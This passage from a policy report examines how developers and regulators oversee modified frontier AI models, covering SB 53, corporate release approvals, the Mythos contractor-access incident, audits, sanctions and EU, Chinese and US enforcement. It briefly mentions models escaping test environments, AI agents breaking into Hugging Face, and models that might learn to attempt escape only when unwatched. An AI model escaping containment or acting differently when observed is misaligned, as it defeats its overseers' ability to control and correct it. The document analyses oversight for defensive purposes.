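| Partner in which the developer owns 30% | Probably not with one of seven board seats; probably yes with the right to fill four | Usually not | The shareholder and partnership agreements |
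| Licensee | No: the licence limits its use of the model but leaves it to run its own business | No | The licence |
| Contractor | Probably not, even if it has no other customer | No | The contract, and its need for access |

SB 53 uses the word "affiliate" only to decide whose revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold for a "large" frontier developer. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million while considering the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

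Suppose the developer in the running example trains a new model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold. Last year the developer had revenue of $180 million, its subsidiary $90 million and the holding company that owns it $260 million. Together they total $530 million, which makes the developer large, although none of the three companies would be large alone. The Act has no rule for counting part of a company's revenue, so a partner with revenue of $2 billion would add either all of it or nothing, and one extra board seat could determine whether the developer is large.

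Large developers must publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, and give some employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Because a group's revenue is pooled, a rich group can't escape these duties by training its models in a small company. Few companies were covered at first. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large.

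### What a parent's framework has to cover

A large developer's framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models" and explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, decides on releases, secures unreleased weights and makes sure its staff follow these procedures. The Act does not require the framework to name or bind affiliates. Whether it covers a subsidiary's work depends on what the subsidiary does.

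If the subsidiary trains its own frontier model, it is the frontier developer. The pooled revenue makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish its own framework. A parent that trained nothing has no duty under this part of the Act, even if it made every important decision.

If a subsidiary builds a product on its parent's frontier model without changing the weights, the model remains the parent's and the parent's framework applies to it. The Act leaves open whether a subsidiary is a "third party". Giving the subsidiary the model for a product counts as deployment if it is a third party; otherwise, the subsidiary's work looks like internal use. The framework has to address both deployment and internal use, so the parent would have trouble arguing that it could ignore the product.

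Like the start-up in the earlier example, a subsidiary that lightly fine-tunes its parent's model probably doesn't become a frontier developer. The parent could then argue that the altered version is no longer one of its own frontier models, which would leave that version outside every framework. A careful parent company would prevent this by stating that its framework covers any version that a company in the group makes or holds.

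Its lawyers may advise against writing that sentence. A large developer that does not follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so each promise about a distant subsidiary adds legal risk, while a vaguer framework still satisfies the Act. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring every framework to cover the developer's affiliates.

### Subsidiaries and shared release approval

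A parent can bind a subsidiary without help from SB 53. It appoints the directors and can dismiss them, but directors who were never told about a safety rule, or who think it unimportant, can break it long before anyone dismisses them. A stronger method is to write "reserved matters" into the subsidiary's constitution. These are decisions that its board may not take without the parent's consent. For the customer-service subsidiary in the running example, they might include:

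- releasing a new version of the model to users, including in a small trial;
- fine-tuning the model or connecting it to another system;
- giving anyone outside the company a copy of the weights;
- hiring a contractor whose staff will have access to the model.

The subsidiary's directors must still obey the law of the country where they work, and they normally owe their duties to the subsidiary rather than the parent. The group's policy should therefore set a minimum that local managers may exceed, and name someone at headquarters to resolve conflicts with local law within a few days. Close involvement in a subsidiary's decisions may also expose the parent to legal claims over the subsidiary's mistakes.

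The parent can require two approvals for each release. A safety lead at the subsidiary confirms that the product works safely for local customers, and a safety office at headquarters confirms that the model has kept its safeguards. The second approval adds little unless headquarters runs its own tests. Suppose each reviewer misses one dangerous fault in five. If they work independently, both will miss only one fault in 25. But if headquarters only reads the subsidiary's summary, it will probably miss the same faults, and the two together will still miss close to one in five.

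Either of the two signatories should be able to stop a release. If the model runs on the parent's servers, the parent can make the rule hard to break by setting those servers to run only versions with both approvals. But if the subsidiary holds the weights, it can release a version before getting approval.

### Partners and the Deployment Safety Board

A partner has its own directors and commercial plans, so the developer has to negotiate for a say in its releases. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and built products on its models, but it made its own launch decisions. The two companies addressed this with a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021.

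In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one had to have its capabilities reviewed before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include a launch in a partner's product. The companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft's description omits who sat on the review board, how it voted, and whether it could block a launch that one company wanted.

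The board's process reportedly failed in 2022, when Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation that reported this, which The New Yorker published in April 2026 and based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

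Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the board had reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch. That may well be true, but if the report is accurate, members of the public had already used the model. A regulator who read only Microsoft's statement would have had no reason to ask about India.

The reported bypass suggests that the board's clearance was a promise between the companies that OpenAI had no practical way to enforce. Microsoft could apparently run the model in Bing whether or not OpenAI agreed. OpenAI could have protested or threatened to withhold later models, but it depended on Microsoft too. This is the governor's dilemma described earlier, in which a central authority hesitates to discipline an intermediary it needs.

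It is unclear whether the board still operates. SB 53 does not require either company to disclose that a joint board exists or what it decides. However, a large developer could describe such a board in its framework and would then have to comply with what it had written.

A developer setting up such a board today could write an agreement that avoids several of these weaknesses. It should define a release as any use by people outside the two companies, so that neither can call a launch a test. It should set a deadline for each review, perhaps ten working days, because a partner facing an open-ended wait has a reason to bypass the board. Each company should be able to block a launch on safety grounds until an outside expert has reviewed the dispute. The developer should also keep control of something the partner needs for each new version, such as the servers or an access key, until the board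 approves that version.

A partner has good reasons to resist that last condition. A developer could use a safety veto to delay a rival product, and Microsoft would be unlikely to build a search engine on a model that its supplier could withhold at will. The outside expert helps here too, because a developer that had to justify each veto to a third party would find it harder to use vetoes for commercial advantage.

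### How outsiders reached Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It gave about 40 companies access so that they could repair their systems first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

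Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group got in partly through the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems (The Next Web, 2026).

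Anthropic published a fuller account in an August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the incident, which came to light through an outside tip in April. Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which pay people to rate and write examples for AI training, had used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

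This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model, the contractors and the two weeks all match. However, The Next Web does not make this connection and mentions only contractors, whereas the group Bloomberg described seems to have included people with no tie to Anthropic.

Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access to the model for about two weeks, so an even faster response would have made almost no difference. Earlier detection would have made a large difference, but Anthropic found out only because somebody told it.

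The same risk report disclosed a wider failure on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons filters did not run there because a setting meant for internal use had switched them off. The setting also stopped the system from sending suspicious conversations for review. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out a dangerous applicant.

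Anthropic later used one of its models to review every message people had sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors try to make a model misbehave. Staff read all the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clear misuse.

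That is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming conversations. If the 30 were drawn at random from the flagged 378, and ten of the 378 were real attempts to get help with a weapon, the sample would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Red-teaming is also the best cover for such an attempt, and the risk report acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. The company had just searched 133 million exchanges, so reading all 378 would have been little extra work.

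Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Its previous risk report, from February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so its risk assessors had not been looking at the contractors.

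### Terms for contractors' access

The table lists the duties that failed in these two incidents and, for each, a control that could have prevented the failure. A developer can write most of these controls into its contracts, but the technical ones work only if the developer also builds them into its own systems.

| Duty | What went wrong | A control that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the people who get access | Vendors did the screening, often poorly | The developer sets the standard and checks a sample of the vendor's files |
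| Limit access to assigned work | Contractors used other models, including Mythos Preview | Personal accounts that open only the assigned model and expire with the job |
| Keep safeguards on | Filters were off for eleven months | Filters on by default, with exemptions only for named people and a fixed period |
| Send suspicious use for review | The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the review | Separate settings, so that someone watches whatever the filters let through |
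| Notice breaches | An outsider had to tell Anthropic | Alerts when an account opens a model it has no assignment for, and a duty on vendors to report within 24 hours |

Subcontractors need their own clause, because a labelling firm may pass work to smaller firms that the developer has never heard of. Developers can adapt wording they already use for confidential documents. Under terms that Anthropic uses for such documents, a recipient may share information only with people who need it and have accepted equally protective duties, and the recipient is responsible for everything those people do. A model-access contract could use the same three rules and add that a subcontractor's staff cannot get accounts until the developer has approved the subcontractor.

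Some contractors need a model with its safeguards off. For example, a tester studying what information a model can provide about pathogens will learn little if a filter blocks every answer. The developer should give that access to a few well-screened people and watch them more closely. In the Anthropic case, an exemption suited to a few specialists applied to everyone on the platform.

The number of people with access matters as much as the wording of the rules. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing their access or letting someone else in. With 400 people, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 4%. With 4,000 people, or 100 at each of 40 companies, it is 33%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, made the same point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about Mythos. He estimated that thousands of people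 at the approved companies had access, and said a leak "was bound to happen".

SB 53 adds little pressure on developers to bind their contractors. Giving a contractor a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger the public report that a release requires. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, but the contractors in the Mythos case never accessed the weights. The developer probably would not have had to report the incident either, because the Act's category for unauthorised access requires that someone obtain or alter the weights and that death or injury result.

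### Whistleblowers who work for contractors

Both accounts of the April incident relied on a person willing to talk, and Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Contractors often see problems before headquarters does, and developers rely on them for much of their safety testing, so it matters whether they can report a danger without losing their work.

SB 53 as enacted does not protect contractors. Its special protection is for a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The codified text on FindLaw has the same definition. The July 2025 version of the bill would have barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that work on catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, according to an Assembly committee's first *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025). By September, the committee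 listed the removal of contractors among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

Even the July version protected contractors less than employees. According to the committee's summary, it barred developers from silencing or retaliating against employees, but for outside firms it barred only silencing. A developer could apparently have let a testing firm speak to the attorney general and then declined to renew its contract.

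Contractors still have some protection under other laws. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to the government. It therefore seems to bar an outside firm from firing a tester it employs for reporting that a developer broke SB 53. But the law would not stop the developer from dropping the firm, and it doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. It also doesn't protect self-employed contractors, though the Institute for Law & AI thinks that one who works full-time for a single developer on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee.

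Anyone, including a contractor, may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. But three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, so this route is of little use for warning of harm before it happens.

A developer can fill the gap by contract. It could let contractors' staff use its anonymous reporting channel, promise not to end a contract over a good-faith report, and require vendors to make the same promise to their workers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) recommends that major AI developers and the companies working with them consider updating their policies and employee contracts to support protected reporting.

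Developers are reasonably concerned about confidentiality, because a contractor who tests an unreleased model learns things that competitors and attackers would like to know. The July bill addressed this by protecting only disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself, and a contract could copy that list. Vendors that lose work for poor performance might also claim that the developer was retaliating for a report, but employers already face such claims from employees and handle them by documenting the reasons for their decisions.

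### Signs of nominal control

A headquarters can have all these agreements and still control very little. It can find some of the warning signs in records it already holds.

Approvals that come after release are the easiest to find. Headquarters can compare the date of each safety approval for the group's last 20 launches with the date the first outside user got access. It should take the access date from server logs, because a local team may not have recorded a small trial as a launch. A check like this in 2022 might have found the test in India.

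The same logs can show signs of unknown subcontractors. If a labelling firm has declared 40 people but 55 accounts have used the model, the firm has to explain the other 15 accounts. Shared passwords can hide extra users, so an account that is active for 20 hours a day is also worth asking about.

Pay incentives can undermine a rule that everyone has accepted. Suppose a local manager loses $10,000 of a bonus for each week that a launch is late. A three-week safety review then costs the manager $30,000, and more if it finds a fault. Headquarters can fix much of this by not counting the weeks in review as delay and by tying part of the bonus to the product's results in later safety tests. Company leaders can also create pressure to rush. In spring 2024, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pushed to hurry through tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, three people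 told reporters, according to the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

Exemptions tend to grow unnoticed. Headquarters should be able to list every account that bypasses a filter, along with who approved the exemption and when it ends. Anthropic's internal setting had spread to about 50,000 people, and a monthly count of exempt accounts would have revealed the spread.

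If a review body has never refused or delayed a product, its reviewers may be lax, or the products it reviewed may all have been safe. Headquarters can find out which by submitting a product with a known fault, such as a model whose refusals it has deliberately weakened, and seeing whether the reviewers catch it. The test should run on an isolated system, and only a few people should know about it in advance.

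## Finding breaches and applying sanctions

A headquarters can test its own reviewers with a deliberately faulty product, but a regulator or developer that sets rules for outsiders also has to deal with people who knowingly break them and expect nobody to notice. Many people who modify models will comply because they care about safety or their reputation. For those who care only about money, the central authority has to make compliance cheaper than breaking the rules.

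### When breaking a rule pays

A self-interested party complies if the cost it would avoid by breaking the rule is less than the expected penalty plus the expected loss of access:

*S* < (*p* × *F*) + (*p* × *A*)

*S* is the saving, *p* is the chance that the centre detects the breach and acts on it, *F* is the penalty it can collect, and *A* is what access to the model is worth to the party.

Suppose two firms could each save $2 million by skipping the required safety tests on a modified model. Each has a 20% chance of being caught and, if caught, faces a collectable penalty of $3 million. One uses a hosted model and would also lose access worth $10 million. The other runs a fork on its own computers.

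| | Hosted customer | Fork holder |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the breach | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected penalty | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Expected loss of access | $2 million | Nothing |
| Total expected loss | $2.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Self-interested choice | Comply | Break the rule |
| Chance of detection needed for compliance | Above 15.4% | Above 66.7% |

A larger fine would deter the fork holder only if the centre could collect it. At a 20% chance of detection, the centre would have to collect more than $10 million to deter it. If the fork holder owns only $1.5 million, no fine will deter it, even if detection is certain.

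The value of access also depends on the alternatives. If the hosted customer could get $7 million of the same benefit from an open-weight model, losing access would cost it only $3 million. Its expected loss would fall to $1.2 million, so it would break the rule too.

Punishing compliant customers by mistake also weakens deterrence. If the centre wrongly punishes 5% of them, breaking the rule raises the hosted customer's risk of punishment by only 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%. The breach then costs the customer an expected $1.95 million, slightly less than the $2 million it saves.

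### Registration, incident reports and tips

An authority learns about many breaches only because somebody reports them. A register lists models and a contact for each, but a modifier who plans to break the rules has good reason not to register. Registration works better if modifiers need it to get something they want, such as a listing on a model-sharing site or rented computing power.

Incident reports can reveal a problem before it causes harm if the law's definition of an incident includes events that haven't yet caused any. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model as incidents, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report such incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a Canary Institute blog post.

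The same post criticises the bill for letting the government receive reports but not investigate them. Reports would need to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and officials could not demand documents or testimony. In aviation, a confidential service collects reports of near misses, and a separate body, the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can compel evidence. The government created a similar board for cyberattacks in 2022 but gave it no such power and no basis in statute, and dissolved it in January 2025 during an investigation.

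Victims may also report sooner than the company responsible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did.

Tips matter most where the authority cannot observe the work itself. Anthropic learned from an outsider that contractors had access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the EU now offers:

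- Engineers, contractors and others with professional ties to a provider can report anonymously, and the authorities can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are.
- Anyone can complain about AI systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, but must give their name. This channel does not cover the duties of model providers.
- Companies that build on someone else's model can complain that its provider has broken the rules.

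The hospital can use the channel for companies to complain about the developer, but a developer that finds a dangerous version of its model can't use it to complain about the modifier. It would have to use the general complaints tool, and only if the version was part of an AI system within the Office's remit.

The EU's anonymous reporting tool accepts reports from contractors, whom California's SB 53 leaves out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit a report, but according to the Canary Institute's post, it does not protect employees who lose their jobs for doing so.

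### Random and targeted audits

Audits can find breaches that nobody reports. Suppose a rule applies to 10,000 modified models and 200 of them (2%) break it. An auditor who checks 150 models at random will find at least one breach about 95% of the time, since the chance that all 150 comply is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 4.8%. But each noncompliant model has only a 1.5% chance of being audited, so the auditor will catch three of the 200 on average.

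At 1.5%, the hosted customer in the earlier example expects to lose only $195,000 by breaking the rule, so it no longer complies. To deter it with random audits alone, the authority would have to check at least 1,539 models a year. At one person-week per audit, that would take more than 30 full-time staff. Deterring the fork holder would take 6,667 audits a year. Both totals would be higher if audits sometimes missed breaches.

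Random audits are better for measuring how common breaches are. If 150 audits find three breaches, the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 6%. That range is wide, but a regulator could still tell from it whether a rule is failing badly.

Auditors are more likely to catch the most dangerous offenders if they choose models by capability and reach. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 models are highly capable and widely used. The auditor could use 120 of its 150 audits on these and the other 30 on models chosen at random from the rest.

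| | Random audits | Targeted audits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit for an offender among the 300 | 1.5% | 40% |
| Chance for any other offender | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Hosted customer's expected loss, if among the 300 | $195,000 | $5.2 million |
| Fork holder's expected loss, if among the 300 | $45,000 | $1.2 million |

The hosted customer now has a clear incentive to comply, while the fork holder still finds it cheaper to break the rule. If breaches are equally common in both groups, targeting finds three on average, the same as random selection, but most of the three will now be in models that could do serious damage.

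Modifiers who know how audit targets are chosen could also try to avoid selection, for example by publishing the same model under several names to keep each download count low. Capability should therefore count for more than reach, because an auditor can test it directly. The 30 random audits leave everyone else with some chance of being audited.

Most experts who have commented on EU enforcement expect or want it to target the leading providers. In *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, Bertuzzi (2024) predicted that the AI Office would lack the capacity to monitor every fine-tuner and would concentrate on the top providers, perhaps checking samples of modified models. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models and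 not wait for a major incident.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor paid by the company it checks has a reason to be lenient. Under the July FRONTIER text, an organisation that assesses the very largest developers would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the auditor a reason to report doubts, though it may also lead to long lists of trivial ones.

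### How the EU's AI Office escalates

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out its formal powers article by article. Together with the informal stage that comes before them, they form five steps:

1. **Dialogue.** The Office discusses a provider's safety practices with it. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice".
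2. **Information request (Article 91).** The Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and model reports.
3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, or the Office's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access over a network or to the source code.
4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Office can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
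5. **Fines (Article 101).** These can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office can impose a fine before it has gone through every enforcement step, because refusing an information request is itself a breach. Sources differ on the maximum fine for a refusal. Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3% or €15 million. The higher figure is probably right, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for refused requests as for other breaches. The lower figure appears in Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

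A provider can also end a case about systemic risk by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. EU competition authorities settle cases in a similar way. For example, a developer whose fine-tuning service lets customers weaken refusals might promise to test every tuned version against the original. The Office could then enforce that promise without first proving a breach.

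The Office first used its formal powers in late August 2026, less than four weeks after getting them. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of information requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the requests to incidents in which models broke out of their test environments.

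The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not establish a breach, and no fine or withdrawal appears to have followed. This pace is normal for the Commission, which opened formal proceedings against several large platforms soon after the Digital Services Act began to apply to them in 2023. None of those cases led to a fine within a year. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

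Staffing may limit the Office more than its legal powers do. It was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. Christoph cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 38 new staff would have just enough time to carry out the 1,539 random audits in the earlier example if they did nothing else.

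A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and the Office is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself. But a 2026 amendment added to its workload by putting it in charge of AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. In the running example, the Office would supervise the subsidiary's customer-service product, while a national authority would supervise the hospital's tool.

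Christoph also says that the Commission plans to place more trust in providers that sign its voluntary code of practice, and to send the rest more information requests and require more detail from them. This is sensible targeting as long as the Office sometimes checks signatories too, since signing is easy.

### Modifiers who are not providers, or who are abroad

The Office's powers over models apply to their providers. A fine-tuner below the EU's compute threshold usually isn't a provider, so the Office cannot use Article 91 to demand its test results or Article 101 to fine it. The authorities would have to use other powers against the hospital or the stranger.

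The Office can ask a model's original developer what it knows about fine-tuned versions and require it to reduce the risks from its fine-tuning service. If the developer hosts the model, that could mean suspending a customer's version.

The EU's rules on AI systems apply to modifiers no matter how little compute they used. Since August 2026, for example, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI. National authorities enforce most of these rules, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

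Regulators can also act through the companies that distribute a product. An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. On the same day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made the request under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, so it did not need to identify the people who make the apps.

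The ban lets a regulator act against someone without relying on their status as a provider. It applies to placing such a system on the market and to using it, and victims can enforce it directly in court. It clearly covers someone who builds a prohibited app on a fork, but less clearly covers someone who posts only the weights, since the ban concerns AI systems.

The EU's power to sanction a company depends more on the company's business in the EU than on its address. Stan quotes Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, who says that a US address does not put a lab beyond the regulator's reach. A large American developer has European customers to lose and probably European assets. If a foreign fork publisher has neither, the EU can collect almost no penalty from it, and losing access to the EU market would cause it almost no harm.

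Enforcing rules against foreign companies can also provoke political retaliation. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, Donald Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs. A regulator that expects such threats may hesitate to act, and a company that expects it to hesitate will think punishment less likely.

### China's filing and registration system

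China checks many AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has a lighter procedure for companies that build on an approved model. If an app directly calls a model already on file, its operator can register with the regulator's local office instead of making a full filing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing. Local offices registered 105 apps that year. Each app must display the name and number of the model it uses.

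The Measures exclude organisations that don't offer a service to the public, so they wouldn't cover the hospital if only its own staff used the tool. They would probably cover a chatbot for patients. If the hospital had fine-tuned the model first, it might need a full filing, because it would no longer be directly calling the version on file. A company that turns a fork into a public app is providing a service, but a stranger who only posts the weights is not obviously doing so.

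Under the Measures, where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Providers must warn users who break the law, restrict their accounts or stop serving them. The regulator can have other agencies block access to a foreign service that breaks the rules.

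The displayed number makes one kind of breach easy to detect, because anyone can see when an app lacks it. This gives China an advantage over the EU, where nobody outside a company might know which model a product uses. But the same Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so the security assessment also serves censorship. Another country could adopt the public number without the review of political content.

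### Three proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal system yet. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

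FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Each day of disobedience would be a separate violation with a penalty of up to $10 million, and deliberate violations would be crimes. The Canary Institute's post criticises the warning system for requiring only the organisations that assess about five of the largest developers to alert the Secretary to an imminent risk.

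MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls that practice a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published the framework behind it, so it is unclear which models it covers.

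SAFE would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use, and the models would have to meet government standards. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

The July FRONTIER text treats modification mainly as something the original developer permits. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as opening a new fine-tuning service or releasing weights. The duty therefore applies while the developer still controls the model. A start-up that fine-tuned the published weights would have no duties under the bill unless its own training made it a frontier developer. The sponsors intended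 this focus. One of them, Scott Franklin, said in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

The July text also has an apparent drafting error about affiliates. It combines a group's revenue and spending but defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". California's SB 53 covers control exercised directly or through intermediaries. Read literally, the federal wording would include a grandparent company but exclude a parent that owns the developer directly. A court might correct this, but Congress could do so with one word.

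| System | Main check on a model | Strongest sanction | Position of someone who modifies a model slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider's own tests, with evaluation by the AI Office if needed | Withdrawal or recall, and fines | Usually not a model provider; product rules may apply |
| China's Interim Measures | Assessment and filing before a public launch | Suspension of the service | Needs registration or filing to offer many public services |
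| FRONTIER (July text) | Audits and reports | Suspension, daily penalties and criminal charges | Usually no duties |
| MONITOR | Approval before release | Refusal of approval | Depends on whether a modified version counts as a new model |
| SAFE (draft) | Government tests before internal or external use | Emergency halt or refusal of release | Depends on whether a modified version counts as a new model |

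If MONITOR or SAFE required approval for every modified version, the regulator would face thousands of applications. A reasonable compromise would be to make the tests of altered copies described earlier, which take place before release, part of the original's approval, and to require new approval only when a modifier adds dangerous capabilities.

### Graduated sanctions or immediate cut-off

With graduated sanctions, the centre starts with a warning and imposes harsher penalties if the party does not fix the problem. This suits most modifiers, who are more likely to have damaged a safeguard by accident than on purpose. The contract clause suggested earlier works this way, since it gives the hospital time to repair its model before the contract ends.

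If a ladder of sanctions always starts with a warning, a self-interested firm will skip its safety tests until it gets one. The first sanction should therefore depend on how serious and deliberate the breach was. It could be a suspension for a concealed failure, and a deadline for repairs for an accidental one that the modifier reports.

Harsh penalties can also discourage self-reporting. Suppose the hosted customer has broken the rule. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of losing $13 million through fines and lost access, an expected loss of $2.6 million. It won't report the breach if doing so means losing the full $13 million. The centre has to set the penalty for a reported breach below $2.6 million to give the customer a reason to report.

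For a deliberate breach, that penalty must also exceed the $2 million saved, or firms could break the rule, confess and keep the difference. Any amount between $2 million and $2.6 million meets both conditions. But if the chance of detection is only 1.5%, the expected cost of silence is $195,000, and no penalty can meet both conditions. Leniency for people who confess therefore works only if the centre would have caught a fair number of them anyway.

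An accidental breach saves the firm nothing, so the centre can waive the penalty entirely if the firm reports promptly and makes repairs. Aviation regulators do roughly this. Pilots and others who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline.

Raising the fine can make breaches more attractive. Suppose the centre doubles the hosted customer's collectable fine to $6 million, and employees become too frightened to report problems, halving the chance of detection to 10%. The expected loss falls from $2.6 million to $1.6 million, less than the firm saves by breaking the rule. The fall in detection is an assumption, but the example shows why a regulator should watch the number of reports after it raises a penalty. Fewer reports could mean that there are fewer breaches or that employees are reporting fewer of them. The Canary Institute's post raises a similar worry about models.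 A developer that must report every escape from a test environment might train its models to stop trying to escape, or accidentally train them to try only when nobody is watching.

An immediate cut-off is justified when a model is causing severe harm or is about to, because a later fine cannot undo a death. A cut-off also works on parties that incentives do not affect, such as a thief using a stolen account. The narrow suspensions and quick independent reviews discussed earlier would limit the harm from a mistaken cut-off.

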